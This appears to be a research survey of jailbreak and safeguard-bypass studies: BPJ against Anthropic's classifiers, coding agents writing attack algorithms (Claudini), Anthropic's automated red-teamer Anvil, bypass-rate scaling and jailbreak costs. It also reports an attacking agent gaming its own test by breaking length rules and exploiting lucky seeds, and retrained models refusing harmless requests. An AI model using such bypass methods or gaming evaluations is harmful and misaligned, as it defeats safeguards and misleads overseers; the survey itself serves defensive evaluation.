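| Attack | Bypass rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Best handmade rival | up to 84% | 10–14% |
| Complex codes | 52–92% | about a third |

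Most of the other jailbreaks got almost nothing past the classifier, and the gap between them and BPJ is too wide to be due to chance. But with only 25 prompts, 92% is 23 successes and 84% is 21, so BPJ's lead in bypass rate over its best rivals could be due to chance. Those rivals did reduce the model's accuracy more than BPJ did. Zhu and colleagues scored the exchanges with the classifier that reads requests and answers together, so their result doesn't show how much the activation probe in the newest design would have caught. They may also have run the search before some of the repairs were in place.

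Even so, the finding undercuts part of Anthropic's argument from three months earlier. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models should not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse. They report a partial exception in preliminary tests on an agentic biology task, where a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, so jailbreaks may impair long tasks more than single answers.

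### Changes later in 2026

According to the February risk report, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had reported, but the repairs had taken longer than it hoped. The company knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation. BPJ did not directly add one, because the institute published the method but kept the passages private.

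Since then Anthropic has put more weight on patterns across requests. When it restored access to Claude Fable 5, it explained that the model's safeguards included reviewing past use for signs of misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a move towards keeping data from the most capable models for 30 days. The stated purpose is to detect hacking campaigns and weapons projects whose individual requests look harmless. Thirty days of records should also make a search like BPJ easier to spot, although Anthropic gave broader reasons for keeping them.

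Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology checks in August by retraining the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the new version still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. Such retraining may well make an old BPJ passage useless, but an attacker could run the search again on the new version, facing whatever obstacles the company's account monitoring then imposes.

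Outside tests since February have had mixed results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in the spring the institute found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. In July the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted.

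## AI agents that search for attacks

UK AISI's specialists spent months devising BPJ, which a program could then run for a few hundred dollars. In 2026, two groups gave AI agents part of the work of devising attacks. Researchers from the AI safety programme MATS, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Imperial College London had coding agents write and test new attack algorithms. Anthropic had Claude attack the company's classifiers, then compared the results with what its bug bounty participants had found.

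### Coding agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026), published in March and updated in June, describes the first experiment. The agents did not write jailbreaks themselves. They wrote the search programs that produce them, all of the gradient-based kind, which adds a few tokens to a request and keeps changing them until the target model gives a chosen output. If that output consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and *x* is the added text, the program tries to minimise

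loss(*x*) = − Σ log *p*( *t*ᵢ | request, *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁ )

where *p* is the probability the model gives each token after reading everything before it. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the chosen output.

The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods with their results and a script for testing new ones. The agent reads the earlier results, writes a new method, tests it on a GPU, studies the results and repeats the process. Within each experiment, every method gets the same amount of computation, so none can score better just by running longer. The loop runs without human help, although the researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started cheating.

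The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, OpenAI's downloadable reasoning guard. The agent searched for attacks that would make the guard skip its reasoning and return a "safe" verdict. It developed its methods on a single harmful question, with a small computing budget so that it could try many ideas. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen, and allowed 300 times as much computation for each attack.

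| Method | Loss, development question | Loss, held-out questions | Success on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The best earlier method outperformed both of the agent's methods on the development question, but it had no advantage on the held-out questions.

Testing on held-out questions also revealed cheating. At about its 95th version, the agent in the first run ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the test. It made the added text longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and started new searches from the best text of earlier ones. These tricks greatly reduced the loss on the development question but did not help on the held-out ones.

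The best agent-written method succeeded on 32 of the 40 questions (80%), and the best earlier method succeeded on 19 (47.5%). That gap is probably too large to be chance. However, both rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the agent-written version with the highest held-out success from each run, and the earlier method was the best of 33. *Claudini* calls these figures attack success rates, but they are bypass rates because there was no main model behind the guard.

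Kanwat bypassed this guard on most of the requests it would normally flag, without using gradients, so the 80% is not an upper limit on how often attackers can bypass it. The more important result is that the agent improved on 33 human-designed methods with no human guidance on what to try.

### Transfer to a hardened model

In a second experiment, the agents developed their methods by trying to make small language models output ten randomly chosen tokens, without using any harmful questions. Random tokens have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so success depends on how good the search is. The agents worked on three models in turn and moved to the next when progress stalled.

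The researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a standard program for tuning an algorithm's settings. They gave Optuna 100 attempts to tune each of the 25 best earlier methods. The agent's sixth method beat Optuna's best result, and the agent eventually reached a loss about a tenth as large.

They then used the agent's methods against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions inside data. Nasr and colleagues had already broken SecAlign in a simulated office. It is not related to the three small models, and the agents had not worked on prompt injection. Each test paired a harmless user instruction with planted text that tried to make SecAlign output a particular word instead. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best method from Opus 4.6 succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best tuned earlier method had a success rate of 82%.

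The researchers also repeated the development stage with other agents: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1.

| Who designed the method | Loss on held-out random tokens | Success against SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| People, with settings tuned by Optuna | 2.45 | 82% |
| GLM 5.1 | 3.64 | – |

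The loss figures come from one of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B. On a smaller, 8-billion-parameter SecAlign, Kimi's method succeeded 92% of the time and Opus's 84%. The result therefore does not depend on one company's model, although GLM did worse than Optuna.

GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut within eight attempts. The input had room for more than the ten target tokens, so GPT-5.5's program could start by putting the target in the input. This was within the rules but did not improve the search, and the researchers told the agent to stop. Against SecAlign, the shortcut version did worse than the tuned earlier methods.

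Making a model output one word is much easier than making an agent steal data, so the 100% result is not comparable with Nasr and colleagues' result. The algorithm transferred, but no finished attack text did, so an attacker would still have to run the algorithm with white-box access to SecAlign. That requirement rules out most commercial systems. The researchers cite this limit as a reason for publishing all the methods and code.

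### Recombination more than invention

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. In the random-token experiment, Opus merged two of its earlier methods, both built on published techniques, and then made 46 variants of the result that differed only in their settings, one of which was its best method. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a search moving again when it stopped improving, such as randomly replacing some tokens, and even these had precedents in other kinds of optimisation.

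The agents did much worse without the library of 33 methods. When the researchers gave them only the best-known gradient method and internet access, Opus's lowest loss on the random-token task rose from 0.12 to 2.12, which is worse than the best earlier methods achieved after ordinary tuning. GPT-5.5's lowest loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Opus found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one it was given.

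The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. Their agents could only run complete tests, whereas a human researcher would examine a half-finished attack and work out why it was failing. A more flexible setup might produce more original ideas, but the researchers did not test this. The two best agents independently arrived at the same basic idea. The researchers suspect it may be a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists. The shared library could also explain why both agents arrived at it.

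Recombining existing methods was enough to raise the bypass rate against a published guard from 47.5% to 80%. The fact that the agents didn't invent new methods matters more for systems whose internals are private. BPJ worked because people found a new way to measure progress from yes-or-no answers. The agents in *Claudini* always had a precise score to improve, so their success is weak evidence that they could have invented BPJ. But now that BPJ's general method is public, an agent might be able to build on it.

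The researchers argue that no defence should be called robust unless it survives this kind of automated research. That seems reasonable for defences with published weights, because the test is repeatable and needs little expert time. But passing the test would not be enough to show that a defence is robust. Data Sentinel, for example, failed against attacks that presented the attacker's task as part of the user's, and a search for odd strings of tokens could easily miss that weakness.

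### Anthropic's goal of beating its bug bounty

Anthropic wanted to know whether automated attackers could replace the people who test its deployed guards. In February 2026, it set a public goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The method had to work on its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports only "moderate confidence" of success. The company expected to face more sophisticated attackers than a bounty can simulate, including large teams working for governments.

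Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

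Comparing the system with the best human submission for each pair is a demanding test, because one good entry from any participant raises the standard for that pair. But the 24 pairs contain only eight questions, and a weakness shared by all three classifiers could produce several wins. Anthropic also chose the criterion, ran the test and judged the outcome. The October announcement, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) repeats, does not give the number of queries, the system's level of access or any results outside biology.

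In November, Anthropic published a fuller technical post and named the system Anvil. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi summarised the post (智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026)). Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions that attack the guarded model in parallel. Researchers can suggest initial strategies, and each session then adjusts its requests based on the responses. Unlike the agents in *Claudini*, these sessions write the attacks themselves.

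### How strong the human competition was

The human results were weaker than a whole bounty programme might suggest. In one of the biology bounties, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, about an eleventh of the hours spent in the first closed test of Constitutional Classifiers. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. On questions where nobody found a jailbreak, Anvil needed only to find any jailbreak to do better than the participants.

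But the modest human results also reflect better classifiers. Anthropic built Anvil because people now struggle to find serious flaws in the time available. After the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average than the human ones, so its advantage in the biology test did not come only from sending more requests.

Anvil may have had better access to the classifiers than bounty participants did. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil had them. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty did not see scores, and those in later bounties may well not have either. If Anvil used scores in the biology test, part of its lead came from information that an outside attacker would lack. The result would still show that Anthropic can find more flaws this way than through a bounty, which was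 the goal, but it would be weaker evidence of how well an automated attacker would do from an ordinary account.

People did try a wider range of approaches. Anthropic took samples of the human and automated attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. People and Anvil shared 30 of these, while 18 appeared only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's. Anvil's attacks scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies unique to Anvil had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those unique to people. The exact counts depend on the samples and on how Claude separated the strategies, but the overall pattern resembles the *Claudini* results. The automated system was better at carrying out known ideas, while people contributed more ideas that the system had missed.

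Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, which in this test meant templates that needed only small changes from one question to the next. Anvil's three templates were more severe than the two best candidates from humans, on average and in the worst case. Five templates are too few to support a general conclusion.

### Tests on hacking and hidden reasoning

Anthropic also tested Anvil on its safeguards against hacking. To succeed, the guarded model had to write working code and carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without triggering a classifier. One set of 41 tasks used old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anvil got the guarded Claude Opus 5 to complete most of the tasks, but on the hardest set it needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

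External experts and Anvil also attempted six hacking tasks on four guarded systems, or 24 combinations. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic disqualified nine of those because its rules required the guarded model to do every step, and the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code.

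That rule makes sense for measuring a classifier, but a real attacker would use a second model for the parts that the first one refuses. The experts' 11 successes may therefore be the more realistic measure of how much protection the whole arrangement gave, though Anvil did better by either count.

The classifiers did increase the number of messages the attacks needed. Most hacking tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without the classifiers and usually 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the largest increase was 28-fold. On a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's best earlier automated system.

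In a test of classifiers meant to stop users from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. A first success depends partly on luck, so the ratio could easily have been different in another run. The experts took more than 27 hours, averaging about one request a second if they sent requests throughout. They must have been using scripts, so the test compared automation directed by people with automation directed by Claude.

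Other figures from the same test depend less on one lucky attempt. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. The most severe leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally serious, but Anvil found them sooner and on more tasks.

### What changed after 2025

People did better than the search program in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest. Coding agents also had trouble breaking defences by themselves that year. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and four colleagues, in which the best agents had a 21% success rate against real defences for image classifiers and 75% against simpler ones designed as exercises.

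Anthropic's results reverse the ranking from the 2025 contest, but the two are not directly comparable. The targets were different, and a crowd of more than 500 had far more chances to produce one success than the two teams of experts who spent 225 hours on a test of Anthropic's hacking safeguards. Nobody has published a test in which a system like Anvil and a crowd of that size attack the same guards with the same information. *Claudini* compared the agents' algorithms with algorithms that people had designed, not with people attacking a guard by hand.

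Better models probably account for much of the change. Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Tools and access may also have helped. The 2025 search program ran one search per scenario, while Anvil runs many sessions and can follow an attack over a long conversation.

People still supplied much of the material in both 2026 experiments. The coding agents needed a library of human methods, and Anthropic's researchers could give Anvil strategies to start from. A bounty can remain useful even if an automated system beats every entry, because a mediocre human jailbreak may contain an idea the system can develop. The 18 strategies that only people used are the obvious ones for it to build on.

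### The same tools for defenders

A developer has only hours or days to test a guard before release, but attackers can spend weeks or months on it afterwards. An automated system helps close that gap, and it can test every new version without waiting for volunteers. Developers can also train the next version on the attacks it finds.

Anthropic used Anvil in this way on the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning. Researchers assembled 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. An evaluation with these sessions took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order.

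Static and adaptive tests can give very different measures of how much a defense has improved. As the classifiers improved, the share of fixed, replayed attacks that they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, nearly an eighty-fold reduction. Against Anvil, which could adjust its attacks, the improvement was only about three-fold. The number of requests Anvil needed for half of the sessions to extract substantial reasoning rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1.

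Anthropic also measured how often attempts in real traffic succeeded. The rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Other safeguards changed during the same period, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole decline to Anvil.

Outsiders can't easily use the public version of Claude to build their own Anvil. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's safeguards, the safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. But this only hinders attackers who rely on a well-guarded model. An attacker who runs a model on their own machines doesn't have to get past a provider's classifiers, and Moonshot AI lets anyone download Kimi K2.6, which matched Opus 4.6 in *Claudini*.

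Agents can also fix faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain another model to reduce one of ten faults, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the benchmark results to improve its next attempt. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help, whereas the library in *Claudini* helped a lot, although the agents in this study could look up published work themselves.

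The repairs also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in automated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. Attacks by someone who studies the repaired model to find what the repairs missed would be a harder test.

A small experiment inspired by Anvil shows another way automated repair can go wrong. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol retrain a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. After 12 hours, the share of graded answers that gave harmful help on held-out questions had fallen from 71% to 0.2%, below the 4% for Google's official release. But the retrained model also refused 7% of harmless requests, compared with 2% for the official release and none before the repair. That increase exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set, although the chosen version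 had stayed within the limit on the questions the agent could practise on.

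## How fast bypass rates rise with tries, queries and money

A guard that stops 99% of attacks still leaves the attacker free to try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a probability *p* = 1% of success, ten tries give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 tries give 63% and 300 tries give 95%. When *p* is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* tries for a 50% chance. A developer who cuts *p* from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from 69 to about 690. This slows the attack, but an attacker who can make enough tries still gets through.

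Real curves rarely follow this formula. Some targets are much harder than others, which flattens the curve. An attacker who learns from failures raises *p* during the attack, which steepens it.

The invented numbers below illustrate the flattening. In both columns, a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average. In the first column, every forbidden question is equally hard, while in the second, half the questions have a success rate of 1.9% per try and the other half 0.1%.

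| Tries per question | All questions equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 47% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

After 100 tries, the attack has succeeded on 85% of the easy questions but only 10% of the hard ones. Most of the remaining questions are hard, so the average success rate rises slowly after that. One try per question would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

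### Random tries without feedback

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simple form of repeated attack. A program makes random changes to a request that the model has refused, sends many versions, and succeeds if any answer is harmful. It learns nothing from its failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the pattern that Hughes and colleagues found, which was a power law:

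−log( success rate after *N* tries ) ≈ *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

Once the attack has succeeded on most requests, the left side nearly equals the share of requests on which it still fails. Each tenfold increase in tries then divides that share by a constant factor, which would be about 2 if *b* were 0.3. If all requests were equally hard, the share would shrink far faster.

Averaging over easy and hard requests can produce a curve like this, but Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. Biroli attacked five small open models, mostly by adding random noise to their internal representation of the input, and found that a simpler picture fitted the results. Each request has a barrier *E*, a single try gets over it with probability e^(−*E*), and the barriers of different requests roughly follow a bell curve. The success rate after *N* tries is then about

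average over requests of [ 1 − exp( −*N* · e^(−*E*) ) ]

The width of the bell curve matters as much as its centre. Biroli's fitted values imply that one try on a typical request succeeded about 6% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 5% against Qwen 2.5 3B. But Llama's barriers varied much more. For a request two standard deviations harder than average, an attacker would need about 475 tries for an even chance of success against Llama and about 45 against Qwen. Biroli adjusted the noise separately for each model, so these figures can be used to compare the shapes of the curves but not the safety of the models.

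In this model, the exponent *b* slowly grows with the number of tries, so extrapolating a power law fitted to the first 100 tries would overestimate how many requests have still not succeeded after 10,000. Biroli's formula, fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request, predicted the results at 10,000 well. It covers only attacks whose tries are independent, so it cannot predict what happens when the attacker adapts to earlier results.

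### Searches that use the score

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, gave a search program the harm scores from Llama Guard 7B, the first model in that series. The program added a few tokens to a harmful text, kept the changes that lowered the score, and tried again. After 320 queries per text, it got 59% of the texts past the guard with five added tokens and 87% with twenty. Two years later, Kanwat's search, with a limit of 300 tries, got 94% of requests past a guard retrained to resist a related attack.

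The same researchers also measured how often they could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduce particular harmful sentences word for word on a limited budget. With at most 10 cents per sentence, they succeeded 79.6% of the time, and doubling the budget raised this only to 86.0%. The success rate seemed to be leveling off because the remaining sentences were hard.

The limit was in the attack itself, because the added text had room for only 20 tokens and many of the sentences that failed were longer than that. When Hayase and colleagues allowed 40 tokens and up to $2 per sentence, all 39 of these longer sentences succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents. A flat curve can therefore mean that one attack has reached its limit, and a tester who sees one should change the attack before attributing the result to the defence.

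### Separating feedback from repetition

These searches combined extra tries with feedback, so their results don't separate the two effects. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of feedback separately, in a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model, the defender, does a job such as drafting replies to support tickets or judging a submitted paper. An attacking model controls part of the input and tries to make the defender break a rule, for instance by revealing a code. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's reply after each one, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. There was no separate guard, so the results are attack success rates against the models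 themselves.

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds is not enough to show where it would level off.

Repetition alone could explain much of this rise, so the figures are weaker evidence for feedback than they look. Gemini's 1.0% is three contests out of 315. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 13% of the time, not far from the 16.8% observed. For the other two models, no successes in 315 first rounds is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

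In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers the same 15 attempts with or without a record of earlier attempts and replies. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none in 540 attempts. At least on those scenarios, the attackers' success depended almost entirely on feedback.

In another set of contests, attackers succeeded 57% of the time when the defender kept no memory of earlier rounds and 31% when it did. A chat service that lets users start a new conversation after every refusal gives attackers the easier version of the task, unless it also tracks each account across conversations.

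Results varied between scenarios much more than the averages show. In a repeat with 60 contests per defender, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret from its session 30 times, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. But attacks that relied on faked authority succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. Against an attacker who can choose the task, Opus and Gemini would each be far weaker than their overall scores suggest.

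Jain and colleagues also replayed the winning sequences of inputs, which worked on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. A contest counted as a success may therefore have produced an attack that doesn't work reliably when reused.

### What still works against recent Claude models

The defenders in that benchmark were behind the leading models by the summer of 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested newer ones. Franco's institute, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), dates the first version to 15 June in its announcement, *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026). That version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1.

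An open model without safety training attacked each target with 7,826 harmful requests on ten broad subjects. Five judge models from different companies then checked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Uses feedback | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over many rewordings | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
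| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | Yes | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and codes | No | 0.2% | 0.04% | – |

Although the second row covers only some of the subjects, the two attacks that use feedback produced 76% of all confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% on Fable 5. Fixed templates almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each model.

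Part of this gap comes from repetition. The table counts a tree search as one attempt, even though it can send a few dozen prompts, while a persuasive rewording is a single prompt. Persuasion therefore did better per prompt than the tree search against Opus 4.8. Franco did not give persuasion as many tries as the tree search, so the study supports the claim that iterative attacks find most of what still works, but not the claim that feedback alone explains their lead.

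About half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three steps. Franco concludes that further iterations gain the attacker little, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from such a short search. Easy requests always succeed first, and three steps give an attacker little time to learn. Nasr and colleagues' search often kept improving for 100 to 200 queries.

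A single persuasive rewording succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% against Fable 5, so a new version is not necessarily harder to break. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Fable 5.1 was more resistant to tree search on child-safety requests, where the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

Fable 5 also returned no answer to 44% of the prompts in the two attacks run on all three models. Among the tree searches that did get an answer, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's lead against tree search therefore came mostly from returning no answer more often. This still protects against misuse, but it may also leave harmless users without answers, and Franco did not measure how often that would happen.

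### The rising time to a universal jailbreak

Other evidence suggests that attackers now need much longer than they used to. AISI found that the time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse rose 40-fold from one model to a later one. AISI says the earlier model took only ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked on it, while the later one required a new jailbreak.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gain did not extend to every subject or company. Davies said in his talk that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of request. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

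AISI has not published a 2026 figure that continues the biological series, and the available figures concern hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's team had taken about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing so far, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

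AISI's testers had much more information than a customer would. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, the exact wording of its policy and its labels for each attempt. The hours they spent are therefore weak evidence of how long an outsider would need. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks they reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

The same document shows that computing power is a poor measure of how thorough a search is. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards active, and none after OpenAI repaired the safeguards. AISI's testers found jailbreaks within hours in a system OpenAI had searched on this scale, though they and OpenAI may have tested different versions.

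The longer search times are compatible with high bypass rates. Better safeguards lower *p*, the chance that any one try works, so the bypass rate rises more slowly with the number of tries. If *p* falls by a factor of 40, a person needs roughly 40 times as long. A program can easily make the extra tries unless someone stops it. Once the search has found a universal jailbreak, the chance of success on the next question can be very high, however long the search took.

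### The price of a jailbreak

Money is a convenient measure because it applies to attacks by both people and programs, but the estimated cost depends heavily on the method of attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

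The researchers, from FAR.AI, collected 67 known techniques and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. The estimated cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

The calculation assumes that the attacker saves money by first trying each candidate on eight requests and running a full test only if it works on at least half of them. It also discounts near-duplicates, because small variations on one trick are not independent attempts.

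| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise increased the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The dollar figures come from the random attacks, so a skilled attacker might pay much less. But the figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

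The count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low. In a check against human labels, the automatic grader missed 23.6% of the successful answers. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues set a strict standard partly to keep a few errors from creating false successes, which makes the comparison between models more reliable than the absolute counts.

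*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower bound of $14,000 for the two strongest models because no attack on them succeeded. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so an attacker who kept trying might succeed. The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts to the target's responses, because running such a search for each model and subject would have cost too much.

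AISI's adaptive search beat an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers for about $330, though it drew on months of research and AISI faced no risk of a ban. The cost of beating a safeguard can therefore vary widely between methods.

### The cases compared

The table below lists results from the five main cases and the adaptive benchmark. Each figure applies to the target and attack named in its row.

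| Study and target | Access | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: PromptGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Attack success 26% with the stock attack, 94% with adaptive search |
| Lee and colleagues: Llama Guard 4 | White-box | 25,600 candidates per request | Bypass rate 8% with a generic attack, 100% with an adaptive one |
| Kanwat: retrained Shieldstral | Score | 300 tries per request | Bypass rate about 1% with prepared attacks, 94% with adaptive search |
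| Anthropic's public challenge: Constitutional Classifiers | The system's replies and a grader's feedback | About 3,700 hours in one week | Four entrants passed all eight questions, one with a clear universal jailbreak |
| AISI: Anthropic's classifiers, November 2025 | Decision-only | About 660,000 queries, or $330 | Answers scored 25.5% on average, or 68% with further prompting |
| *Claudini*: gpt-oss-safeguard | White-box | The same computation for every method | Bypass rate 47.5% with the best human-designed method, 80% with an agent's |
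| Anthropic's Anvil: biology classifiers, 2026 | Probably scores | 24 to 48 hours | Beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied one |
| Jain and colleagues: three models without a guard | Full replies | 15 rounds | Attack success 0–1% in the first round, 8–17% by the last |

The last column doesn't provide a valid ranking of the guards or the attacks because the rows use different measures. Some are based on texts that got past a guard, others on completed attacks, and AISI's on how much technical detail the answers contained.

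The budgets are also in different units. Kanwat's 300 tries produced one attack on one request, whereas AISI's 660,000 queries produced text that worked on many questions. An attacker with 3,000 questions would need more queries with the first method than with the second. There is no fixed way to convert an hour of a skilled person's time into tries or queries.

The comparisons within a row are more informative, because the target stays the same. In the three rows that compare prepared or generic attacks with adaptive ones, the guards stopped most of the prepared or generic attacks but almost none of the adaptive ones. Attackers bypassed small filters that revealed their scores with a few dozen queries, and a repaired guard within 300 tries. Anthropic's much stronger classifiers, which revealed only their decisions, withstood hundreds of thousands of tries. Nobody has yet tested how much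 of that difference comes from the stronger guard and how much from hiding the score.

### What a bypass figure should state

A bypass rate can mean almost anything until the tester explains how the test worked. A useful report would give all of the following:

- The attacker's access, including anything an ordinary user would not have. AISI's hours against GPT-5.6 would be easy to misread without the fact that its testers could see the monitor's reasoning.
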